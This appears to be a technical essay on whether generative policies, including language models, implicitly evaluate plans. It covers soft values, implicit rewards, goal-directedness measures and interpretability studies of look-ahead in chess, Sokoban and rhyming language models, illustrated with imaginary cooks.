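Active inference is a theory of brain function that deliberately puts preferences in the prior. In this theory, an agent's model of what it will observe is biased toward what it wants to observe, and the agent acts to make the predictions come true. For example, someone who feels cold but whose model predicts being warm will put on a coat. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that the agent needs no explicit reward function, because a distribution over preferred future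 observations takes its place. That distribution covers observations, whereas Nadia's habits are a distribution over plans. If Nadia worked by active inference, she would expect to see delighted guests and cook to make that happen.

*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) found that it matters whether the prior or the reward holds the preference, even though the two can trade off freely in the reward-tilted distribution. The paper compared active inference with control as inference, in which the agent keeps an unbiased model of the world and treats success as additional evidence. The two approaches optimize different quantities.

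With control as inference, Nadia forecasts how her guests will react to each dish and separately assigns a reward to each reaction, so she can change either one without changing the other. Active inference allows less freedom to do this, because the model she uses to predict what she will see also contains what she would like to see. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) likewise attributes the remaining mathematical difference between the approaches to where they encode goals.

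The two approaches also explore differently. Suppose Nadia has a new oven and doesn't know how hot it runs. Active inference gives her a reason to test it, because its objective includes a bonus for information she expects to gain. Standard control as inference has no such bonus, so she would try the oven only when the randomness in her choices led her to. Millidge and colleagues also constructed a version of active inference that puts the preference in the likelihood, the part of the model that connects hidden states to observations. When the agent can see the full state of the world, this version has the same objective as control as inference.

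We can use the algebra to move a preference from the reward to the prior, or back, without changing behavior only if the agent uses the prior for nothing except choosing plans. If the prior also guides perception or learning, moving the preference creates a different agent.

### Using a real checkpoint as the prior

For many language models, the training history suggests a natural way to separate the prior from the reward. The prior is a copy of the model saved before training, and β is a number the developers set, as in the method of Rafailov and colleagues. Once both are fixed, only one set of rewards fits the finished model, except that any constant can be added to the rewards for each prompt.

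These rewards measure what the training changed, so they leave out preferences the model already had. Suppose a pretrained model responds to a rude message with an insult 10 percent of the time. A first round of training reduces this to 1 percent, and a second round, which teaches the model to be brief, leaves it at 1 percent. If we treat all polite replies as one plan and all insults as another, the finished model's implicit reward at β = 1 is 2.4 higher for politeness than for insults when measured from the pretrained model. The two rewards are equal when measured from the model after the first round. Which checkpoint to use as the reference depends on whether we are interested in all the training or only the second round.

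The checkpoint is also a fact about the model's past. Two developers could start from different models and arrive at the same finished one, which would have two different implicit rewards. It is hard to say what the checkpoint would be for a person. We could compare Omar's cooking with his cooking before he became a vegetarian, or with that of the average cook in his town. Either comparison would tell us something about him, but we have no special reason to treat either baseline as his prior.

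### Changing the situation

Another approach is to look for a reward that stays the same when the situation changes. The three columns of implicit rewards for Nadia's policy lead to different predictions for an evening when dinner matters twice as much to her, so that every reward doubles while the prior and β stay the same. The probability that she makes the soufflé is 52 percent if her old habits are the right prior, 13 percent if the right prior gives every dish equal probability, and still 21 percent if the right prior is her current policy.

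Some changes would not help us distinguish the three accounts. If the shops run out of pasta, all three predict that she will keep making curry and soufflé in the ratio of 39 to 21. The test with doubled rewards works only if the importance of the dinner affects her rewards but not her habits.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agency by changes like these. Under its definition, an agent is anything that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

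The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. It gets the cheese 70 percent of the time if it tries to go right, and 30 percent if it tries to go left. If the experimenters either move the cheese so that it is usually on the left or change the ice so that the mouse usually slips, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start trying to go left.

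These responses do not show whether the mouse wants the cheese or just wants to be in a particular square. To find out, the experimenters make its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this procedure into an algorithm that identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals, and prove that it is correct under certain assumptions.

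The same approach could distinguish between the possible origins of Omar's habits, which his four probabilities cannot do. Suppose a shop starts selling chicken that is grown without harming animals but smells the same when roasted. Omar may start cooking it if he avoids meat because he cares about animals, but he won't if he dislikes the smell. A kitchen fan that removes the smell would give him a reason to cook ordinary chicken only if the smell was what put him off. If he avoids meat just because nobody cooked it when he was growing up, he may keep avoiding it after either change.

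This test can identify what Omar cares about, but it doesn't give a unique number for how much he cares. Its guarantee also assumes that agents choose the best available policy in every situation. If Omar cares about animals but takes a year to notice the new chicken, a short experiment would wrongly suggest that he doesn't care.

The result also depends on which variables the experimenters include. If they leave out the real goal but include a variable that leads to it, the algorithm can label that variable as the goal. They also have to decide where the system begins and ends. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent on their definition once its weights are frozen, because it will not adapt when the effects of its actions change. The policy together with its training process is an agent, since training in a different environment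 would have produced a different policy. A language model with frozen weights may still adapt if a user tells it about the change.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behavior

Another view, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

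To measure goal-directedness in a single decision, the researchers choose a utility function and suppose that the agent starts with equal probabilities for all its actions, then multiplies each by exp(utility/β). They use whichever β best predicts the agent's actual choices. The agent's goal-directedness is the average log probability that this prediction gives to those choices, minus the average for uniform guessing.

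A mouse can go toward some cheese or away from it, and it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. If the utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50. Uniform guessing has −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

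The method fits β to the data, so the arbitrary scale of the utilities doesn't affect the result. But the fitted β can be negative, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that runs toward it 80 percent of the time. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the first mouse a negative score instead, but they keep the simpler version.

The equal starting probabilities matter more. Nadia has changed her cooking considerably to please her guests, raising their average enjoyment from 0.35 to 0.81. But if we use their enjoyment as the utility, her goal-directedness is only 0.03 out of a possible 1.10, and the best-fitting β is negative, as if she were very slightly inclined to displease them. This is because the measure compares her with a cook who chooses dishes at random, who would achieve an average of 1, rather than with her old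 habits.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a different measure. It uses two ways of generating policies at random, one more goal-directed than the other, and is based on how much more likely the observed policy is under the first than the second. Someone again has to choose which two ways to compare.

When researchers don't know an agent's goal, they can search for the utility function that best predicts its behavior. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal area without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. As they enlarged the goal area, an optimal agent's measured goal-directedness toward its true reward fell, because more policies could reach the area without aiming for it. But when they searched over utility functions, its measured goal-directedness stayed high. The agent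 always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted its behavior better than its true reward did.

Any measure of this kind also has to rule out the trivial answer that an agent's goal is to do whatever it does. If the utility function can depend freely on the agent's actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let researchers restrict the utility function to outcomes, such as the location of the cheese, and leave out the actions. For the same reason, they think it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes. The implicit reward of a text is a utility function that depends freely on the model's actions, since the text is what the model does.

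## What a step-by-step generator must know about unfinished plans

So far, we have treated each plan as a single item with one probability, like a dish on Nadia's list. But a language model writes a plan one token at a time. To produce complete plans with the right frequencies, a step-by-step generator must take each step with the right probability, which depends on how the unfinished plan could end.

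### The soft value of a partial plan

Let s be a partial plan, such as the first ten tokens of a text. Suppose the prior completes s many times over. We exponentiate the reward of each completed plan, average the results, and take the logarithm to get back to the scale of rewards:

V(s) = β log E[exp(r(x)/β)]

V(s) is the soft value of s. For a complete plan, nothing remains to average over, so its soft value is its reward.

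The best policy gives each complete plan the probability π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. Adding this up over all the plans that begin with s gives the probability that the best policy begins with s:

π*(s) = π0(s) exp(V(s)/β) / Z

The same formula holds for sa, the partial plan that results from adding step a to s. Dividing the probability of sa by the probability of s gives the probability that the best policy takes step a once it has reached s:

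π*(a | s) = π0(a | s) exp([V(sa) − V(s)]/β)

The best policy takes a step more often than the prior does when the step raises the soft value, and less often when the step lowers it. A generator that uses different probabilities at any partial plan it can reach does not sample exactly from the reward-tilted distribution.

The probabilities of the possible next steps have to sum to one, which ties the soft value of a partial plan to the soft values one step later:

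V(s) = β log Σ π0(a | s) exp(V(sa)/β)

This is the soft Bellman equation for the case in which all the reward comes at the end. The ordinary Bellman equation, a basic tool of reinforcement learning, gives a partial plan the value of its best next step. The soft version gives it a value between the average over next steps and the best of them, closer to the best when β is small. We can find every soft value by working backward from the rewards of complete plans. The soft value V(s) is the highest total of reward minus penalty that a policy can still get from s. Before the first step, it equals β log Z.

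### A plan with two steps

Ines begins dinner by either boiling water or separating eggs. Boiling water leads to pasta with tomatoes or pasta with butter, and her guests don't care about either. Separating eggs leads to a soufflé, which they love, or a meringue, which they can't stand. She habitually flips a coin for every choice, so her prior gives each dish a probability of 1/4. The table shows the rewards and the best policy at β = 1.

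| First step | Dish | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil water | Pasta with tomatoes | 0 | 1 | 4.5% |
| Boil water | Pasta with butter | 0 | 1 | 4.5% |
| Separate eggs | Soufflé | 3 | 20.1 | 90.7% |
| Separate eggs | Meringue | −3 | 0.05 | 0.2% |

Under her habits, both first steps lead to an average reward of zero. But the average exponentiated reward is 1 after boiling water and about 10.07 after separating eggs, so the soft values are 0 and 2.31. Since the two steps are equally likely under the prior, the best policy separates eggs with probability 10.07/11.07, or 91 percent. After separating eggs, it makes the soufflé 99.8 percent of the time.

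If Ines judged first steps by their average reward, she would still flip a coin for the first step. Even if she then made the second choice perfectly, her total reward minus penalty would be 1.15, compared with 1.71 for the best policy. The 91 percent already accounts for her almost always choosing the soufflé once the eggs are separated. The figure falls to 51 percent with β = 10, when staying close to her habits matters far more, and rises to 99.5 percent with β = 0.5.

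This assumes that Ines makes the second choice herself. If a faulty oven made it random whether the eggs became a soufflé or a meringue, separating them would be worth only the average of 3 and −3, and she would have no reason to prefer it.

These probabilities give shard theory's critic a better argument than the one about Omar's four dishes. Rearranging the formula for a single step gives

β log[π*(a | s) / π0(a | s)] = V(sa) − V(s)

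The left side is the implicit reward of one step, and the right side is how much that step improves the plan's prospects. For Ines, separating eggs has an implicit reward of 0.60, and choosing the soufflé afterward has an implicit reward of 0.69. Their sum is 1.29, which is the soufflé's reward of 3 minus 1.71, the situation's value before she started. An observer who knew her habits could therefore evaluate the dish before it exists. The critic can say that a biased generator scores unfinished plans as well as finished ones, because its probabilities imply a value for every unfinished plan.

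The argument applies to every generator, because every policy is the best one for its own implicit reward. It therefore doesn't show that a generator evaluates unfinished plans itself. Ines could choose her first step by spinning a wheel on which eggs take up 91 percent of the circle. The wheel's probabilities would match the soft values exactly, but whoever painted the wheel would have done the evaluating.

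### Language models as scorers of whole texts

Two papers work this out for language models. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) extends Direct Preference Optimization, a training method that scores each text by its implicit reward, from whole answers to single tokens. A language model produces a raw number, or logit, for each possible next token, then exponentiates and rescales the logits to get probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the total value of taking an action in a given state and acting well from then on. Rafailov and colleagues show that the logits of any language model are the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. They add that this reward may not be smooth or well behaved, so it may not resemble anything a person would recognize as a goal.

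Some of their evidence suggests that training on whole answers can produce sensible values for single tokens. They tested a model with 2.8 billion parameters that had learned from people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had asked for $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers changed the summary to say the offer was $250,000 for a management position, then computed the implicit reward of each token. The rewards changed mostly at the false salary and the false job level, although nobody had labeled individual words for the model. This was a qualitative check on a few examples.

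The theory also predicts that, for an optimal policy, searching for the most probable text is equivalent to searching for the best combination of reward and prior probability, using the soft value to judge unfinished texts. Rafailov and colleagues tried this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. With five beams, the model's summaries beat the human-preferred ones 10 to 15 percent more often than with one. With more than five, the summaries became far longer and won less often, a common sign that a search has begun to exploit errors in a learned reward.

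Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, start from whole texts. An energy-based model gives each complete text a score and makes the text's probability proportional to e raised to that score. The reward-tilted distribution is one example, in which the score is r(x)/β plus the logarithm of the prior probability. An autoregressive model, the usual kind of language model, scores only the next token given the text so far. Blondel and colleagues prove that the two kinds correspond one to one. To convert an energy-based model, they set each next-token score to

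q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(sa)

where r(s, a) is the part of the text's score that the token contributes directly. Subtracting V(sa) from q(s, a) converts the model back. This is the soft Bellman equation again, except that here V is the logarithm of a sum and not of an average, because the prior is already inside the score. Blondel and colleagues derive it from nothing more than the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

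The two directions require very different amounts of computation. To recover the whole-text score of a 100-token text from a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000, we need about 5 million next-token scores, which a computer can easily handle. To compute exact next-token scores from whole-text scores, we would have to sum over all possible continuations, which is as impractical as computing Z. Developers instead train a network and hope that its next-token scores end up near the right ones.

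If the network's next-token scores are close enough to the correct ones, its distribution will be close to the target. Blondel and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most 2T times the largest error in any next-token score, where T is the maximum length. If texts can have 1,000 tokens and no score is off by more than 0.001, the divergence is at most 2. This guarantee is loose, since Ines's best policy has a divergence of only about 1 from her coin flips. The true divergence may be much smaller, because the bound uses the worst error at every step and counts errors on partial texts that the model would almost never write. Blondel and colleagues also note that some transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can make the largest error as small as we like, although the known proof requires the network's internal width to grow with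 the vocabulary.

Their experiments used artificial languages small enough to compute every sum exactly. They trained one transformer to score complete sequences and another to predict the next token. Both approached the same minimum loss, as the theory predicts, and their losses stayed close throughout training. When they applied the conversion formula to the ideal energy-based model's scores, the results closely matched the trained next-token model's scores.

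The result bears on a dispute about whether next-token prediction can teach planning at all. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that it is shortsighted, because during training the model always sees the correct text so far and predicts only the next token. Blondel and colleagues reply that a model which perfectly minimized the next-token loss would take all possible futures into account, so any failure must come from not reaching the minimum. They concede that the minimum may be hard to reach. A next-token score has to combine the merit of the token with the value of everything that could follow it, and the network must compute both from the text so far. They leave open how much harder this score is to learn than a score for finished texts.

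The lay summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* goes a little further and describes a perfect next-word predictor as acting as if it had planned its whole response in advance. That is a fair description of behavior, but the proof is about functions, which pair inputs with outputs. It doesn't show what algorithm a finite network runs to compute one. Ines's 91 percent could come from calculating the soft values or from spinning the wheel.

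### Paying for a decision now or in advance

Calculating and spinning the wheel correspond to direct and amortized optimization. For each new problem, a direct optimizer generates candidate answers, evaluates them and keeps the best, as Ruth does when she reads and marks a thousand recipes. An amortized optimizer does most of the work beforehand, by learning a rule that goes straight from a problem to a good answer. The term "amortized" comes from accounting, since the work of learning the rule is spread over all its later uses. Omar can come up with three ideas in a few seconds because he has spent twenty years cooking without meat.

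Language model training involves the same trade-off. Blondel and colleagues ask why training is needed at all if a formula already gives the best policy. It is needed because drawing texts directly from the formula would usually require a slow process of repeated random changes to a draft. Reinforcement learning does its computation in advance so that the finished model can write the text once, from left to right.

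The two methods lead to different choices when circumstances change. Suppose Ines learns this evening that a guest is allergic to eggs. She will boil water if she calculates her choices from rewards, but if she uses the wheel, she will separate eggs until somebody repaints it. Extra thinking time also helps her more when she calculates than when she uses the wheel.

Many systems mix direct and amortized optimization. A trained network is a product of amortized optimization because training has fixed its weights, but those weights could in principle carry out a small direct search each time the network runs. Researchers can seldom tell whether they do from inputs and outputs alone, so they have looked inside networks for representations of future steps and altered them to see whether the behavior changes. The important question for shard theory is whether they also find a separate score that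 the network computes for each candidate plan and then uses to choose among them.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through future positions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network receives a position and gives each legal move a probability in a single pass. Even without search, its rating on the website Lichess is above 2600.

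Their test set contained about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version of the network does not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook delivers checkmate on the third move, counting both players' moves. If the network finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, information about the rook's move should affect the probability it gives the knight's move.

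Leela keeps a separate set of activations, the numbers inside the network, for each square of the board. The researchers slightly altered each puzzle, ran the network on the altered version, and copied the activations for a single square into the run on the original puzzle. If this technique, called activation patching, makes the answer worse, that square held information the network needed. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from the squares directly involved in the alteration and in the first move, patching the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

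They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 connections in the same component to zero all at once. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to predict the third move. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe trained the same way on a network with random weights.

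The evidence is strong that Leela represents and uses a good future line, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. But Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search with a grader would. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela processes more than one possible sequence and can use information up to seven moves ahead. However, a network could do this without scoring each sequence and picking the one with the highest score.

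Leela's network has two sets of output layers on a shared body. The policy head gives the move probabilities, and the value head is an explicit evaluator that predicts the result of the game. If the policy's probabilities simply expressed the network's evaluation, the more probable of two moves should also have the better predicted result.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move a chess network would have chosen if it had stopped at each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the final output preferred another. The network's look-ahead mechanism still worked in these puzzles. Patching and cutting connections had effects similar to, but somewhat smaller than, those Jenner and colleagues reported, and a probe could identify the third move up to 79 percent of the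 time.

The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of these puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Yet in 97 percent of them, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the winning move than after the network's own choice. To see this, the researchers had to play each move and run the network again on the new position. Letting the value head choose between the two moves would have fixed nearly all of the errors.

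Sandmann and colleagues attribute the errors to a learned preference for safe play that takes over in the last layers. To test this, they shifted the activations in a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 72 percent of the forgotten solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change fixed 519 failures and caused 129 new ones.

The disagreement between the heads matters for the critic's argument. If we use equal probabilities for all legal moves as the prior, the policy head's implicit rewards put the quiet move above the sacrifice. The value head puts them the other way round. The identity guarantees the first ranking but gives no reason to expect it to match the second, even though both come from one network. (Because the researchers selected puzzles that the policy got wrong, the 97 percent is not a measure of which head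 is more reliable in general.)

### Plans that compete without a separate score

In the game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one sits on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible, and it helps to think ahead. A network called DRC learned the game by trial and error and has no built-in simulator of what its moves will do. It does several rounds of internal computation before each move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that DRC solves 4.7 percent more levels if it sees the opening position ten times before it has to act.

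In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read whether the agent would later step onto each square of the grid or push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes' outputs form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on a map of the level. These routes appear before the agent moves and become more accurate if the researchers make the agent stand still for five turns.

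To test whether the agent uses these routes, the researchers built 200 levels in which it could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. It normally takes the short one. They then added numbers to its activations that marked the short path as unused and pointed the agent toward the long one. With this change in the last of its three layers, the agent solved the level by the long path 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent when they added random numbers of similar size. In another 200 levels, which offered a short and a long way to push a box, the same change succeeded 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent for random numbers. Changing the first layer instead succeeded 56.2 percent of the time in these box-pushing levels.

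Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. Their evidence that their agent does this is a set of examples. In one, the agent starts to plan a tempting route, which proves to be blocked, and then switches to a longer one. They didn't locate a score that caused the change.

Taufeeque and colleagues came closer by analyzing the mechanism in another network of the same design. The network stores its plan in 59 "path channels", each a grid with one number per square. A high number in a "down" channel means that the agent expects to push a box down from that square, or to move down from it. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier turns reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while doing so to 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3 percent.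 In 88 percent of cases, the researchers could change the agent's next action by altering the path channels for boxes and for the agent.

Routes grow one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. A wall produces negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes would send a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher numbers remains. When the researchers cut the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

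The numbers in the path channels therefore record the plan, and their strength determines which plan the network selects. Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a Q-function, and consider the network a real example of an AI system that learned to pursue a goal by internal reasoning. This supports the critic, since part of the generator does act like an evaluation of its candidates.

The agent lost 0.1 reward for every step during training, so if the path channels worked like that reward, a long route would have a lower value than a short one. But the numbers that decide between routes don't fall as a route gets longer. The agent usually takes the shorter route because routes grow at a limited speed and a short one connects a box to a target first. Knowing this, the researchers could get the agent to take the longer of two routes. An observer who inferred a reward from the agent's ordinary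 behavior would mistake this effect of growth speed for a penalty on length. Similarly, in Turner's account of valuing candy, the person's choices need not depend on a number that rises with the amount of candy in a plan.

This network also has a value head, which learned to predict future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, its estimate can reflect the length of the planned route. But the value head takes the plan as input, and the network forms the plan without using that estimate.

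### Planned rhymes

Language models offer a harder test, because they have to plan in many domains and are much larger. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line that ends in "grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only at the last word. Instead, the researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. (A feature is a pattern of activation that goes with a particular concept.)

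The "rabbit" feature also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. It promoted the comparison that begins with "like", and when the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a line that led to "habit". They then activated a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time. After a first line about gray clouds and falling rain, for instance, it wrote, "And all the world is wet and green". In the couplet about the rabbit, the change had an effect only when made at the line break, not at any later word.

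The formula for a single step requires this kind of behavior. If only rhyming lines get a good reward, the word "like" is worth more when it leads toward "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues identified two candidate endings and showed that these affect the words leading up to the end of the line, but they did not describe a component that scores "rabbit" against "habit". As in the Sokoban network, the model may compare the endings only through the strength of their features. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan.

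Later studies disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used simpler methods and found implicit planning of rhymes even in the smallest models tested, although it was weaker there. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activations either at the line break or at the first word of the new line. In the Gemma 3 family, the line-break probes were more accurate by 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. A probe can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

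*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced what caused the rhyming word in successful couplets and found little planning in larger models at the start of the second line. In one couplet by a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry became active about halfway through and helped produce the rhyme.

A model can start a line before selecting a rhyme and still follow the formula. If almost any opening can still lead to some rhyme, the openings have nearly equal soft values, and planning early would help very little. Early planning matters when the first few words can rule out a good ending.

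### Predictions of success inside language models

Another approach is to look for the evaluation directly. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict, from a model's activations just before it answers a question, whether the answer will be correct. The probe worked almost as well when limited to fewer than 1 percent of the neurons in a layer, which they named "value neurons" after neurons in animals that respond to how valuable something is. The predictions were only moderately accurate before the model began its answer and better by the end.

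They then set the top 1 percent of value neurons in one layer to zero, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason about mathematics. The model had solved 75.2 percent of the problems in a standard test. Accuracy fell to between 1.2 and 37.0 percent, depending on which of four early layers they changed, but stayed at about 75 percent when they removed the same number of random neurons. The damage was largely specific to reasoning. On questions that mainly require remembering facts, removing the value neurons in the second layer raised accuracy by 3.6 points on one test and lowered it by 3.0 on another.

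Xu and colleagues motivate their search with the theory of soft values, reasoning that a capable policy may have to encode something about value. What their probe estimates is slightly different, namely the chance that the model's own continuation will succeed. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the two are closely related. If the prior would complete a partial answer correctly with probability p, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the soft value is

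V(s) = β log[1 + p(exp(1/β) − 1)]

The soft value of a partial answer rises with p, the prior's chance of success from that point, so ranking partial answers by either one gives the same order. Ranking them by the trained model's chance of success can give a different order, because training changes how the model would finish each one.

A second probe estimates how the chance of success changes from one paragraph to the next, and Xu and colleagues used it to guide a search over possible continuations. So researchers can use a generator's activations to grade unfinished plans. It is less clear that the model uses the same information to choose what to write. Its activations could indicate that a problem is hard, and so that the model will probably fail, without the model comparing two ways of tackling it.

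The experiments with zeroed neurons do not settle this, because removing any part that reasoning depends on would lower accuracy, whatever that part did. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary. They point out that the value neurons overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, and that probes trained on different sets of answers may not select the same neurons.

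## Scoring plans without being able to produce them, and the reverse

Xu and colleagues' probes extract an approximate grade from a language model's activations. The implicit reward would give an exact score for any finished plan, but to calculate it we need the probability that the policy gives the plan. For an ordinary language model, we can easily calculate this by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens. We have no such probabilities for Omar's habits, and we could watch him cook for a year without learning the probability of a dish he never made.

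Computer scientists distinguish between a generator, which produces outputs with the right frequencies, and an evaluator, which takes a possible output and returns its probability. The implicit reward compares the results of two evaluators, one for the policy and one for the prior. One evaluator alone is not a grader, since a probable plan need not be a good one. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) proved in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* that, under a widely believed assumption, a distribution can have a small generator without having a small evaluator.

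### Menus that are easy to produce and hard to evaluate

The example is a family of simple circuits, which we can picture as a restaurant kitchen. Each ingredient has a 50 percent chance of arriving on a given day, independently of the others. The chef can make each dish with any one of up to three ingredients. For example, the soup can be made with leeks, onions or shallots. The day's menu lists every dish for which at least one suitable ingredient arrived.

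Anyone who knows the recipes can generate menus with the right frequencies by flipping a coin for each ingredient and listing the dishes. But to find the probability of a particular menu, we have to work out what fraction of possible deliveries would produce it, and with 100 ingredients there are about 10^30 possible deliveries.

A clever shortcut might avoid going through them all, but Kearns and colleagues show that a general shortcut is unlikely to exist, because menus can encode logic puzzles. Suppose saffron buns, which require saffron, are missing from the menu. Then no saffron arrived. If the menu does include a risotto that can use saffron, leeks or onions, then leeks or onions must have arrived. A longer menu can express a long list of conditions of this kind, and its probability is proportional to the number of deliveries that satisfy all of them. Counting these deliveries is as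 hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Small evaluators for all such kitchens would therefore require circuits of polynomial size that solve every counting problem of this type. (A circuit has polynomial size if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube.)

Even so, an observer can learn the generator just by collecting menus. If the soup is missing on one day in eight, it has three possible ingredients, since all three fail to arrive with probability 1/8. If the risotto also has three, and both dishes are missing on one day in 32, they have five ingredients between them and so share one. The algorithm of Kearns and colleagues combines many such comparisons to determine which dishes share which ingredients. With high probability, the result is an exact copy of the generator, although the observer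 may have no feasible way to compute how likely a given menu is.

The backward formula gives every possible menu an implicit reward relative to any prior that can produce it, though calculating that reward may not be possible.

Language models usually avoid this difficulty because their only random choices are the tokens they output. The difficulty returns when a model reasons before it answers, because the probability of the final answer is then a sum over every chain of thought that could have led to it. We can easily compute the implicit reward of the whole text, including the reasoning. But the implicit reward of the answer alone requires that sum, which we can only estimate by running the model many times, and the estimate will be poor for rare answers.

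### Plans that are easy to check and hard to produce

Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (1996) showed that the opposite can also happen. For some distributions, a learner can efficiently find an evaluator but cannot feasibly find a generator that approximates the distribution closely.

Digital signatures show how someone can score outputs without being able to produce them. Suppose an office sends out random messages, each with a signature, and every message has exactly one valid signature. Anyone with the office's public key can check a signature, and so can state the probability of any pair of message and signature, which is zero if the signature is invalid and the same tiny number for every valid pair. But producing a valid signature for a new message requires the office's secret key. Someone without it could only copy old signed messages, which cover a tiny fraction of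 the distribution. *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning* (2019) describes a similar case for language models, in which every string satisfies a cryptographic condition. A model that scores whole strings can easily learn how much the condition matters, but a model that writes one symbol at a time has no chance of generalizing, even from large amounts of data.

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved a theorem about this kind of gap in autoregressive models in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. In their example, each text is a logical formula followed by a proposed solution. The formula might be "(A or not B) and (B or C)", and one solution that works makes A and B true and C false. A text gets a positive score if its solution works and zero if it doesn't. A program can compute the score quickly because it only has to substitute the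 values into the formula.

An autoregressive model must write the formula before generating a value for A. To give "true" the right probability, it must compute whether any solution makes A true and, if so, what share of the solutions do. Computing even the first part for every formula would solve the satisfiability problem, one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

Lin and colleagues conclude that no compact autoregressive model can represent this distribution. "Compact" means that the number of parameters and the running time grow only polynomially with the length of the text. The result holds even if training uses unlimited data and computation, because it concerns what the finished model can compute. Compact autoregressive models also fail at rougher versions of the task. None can give positive probability to exactly the valid texts, and any that gives positive probability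 to all of them must rank some invalid text at least as high as a valid one. For a related distribution, they can't even reliably estimate the next-symbol probabilities to within a constant factor, however large.

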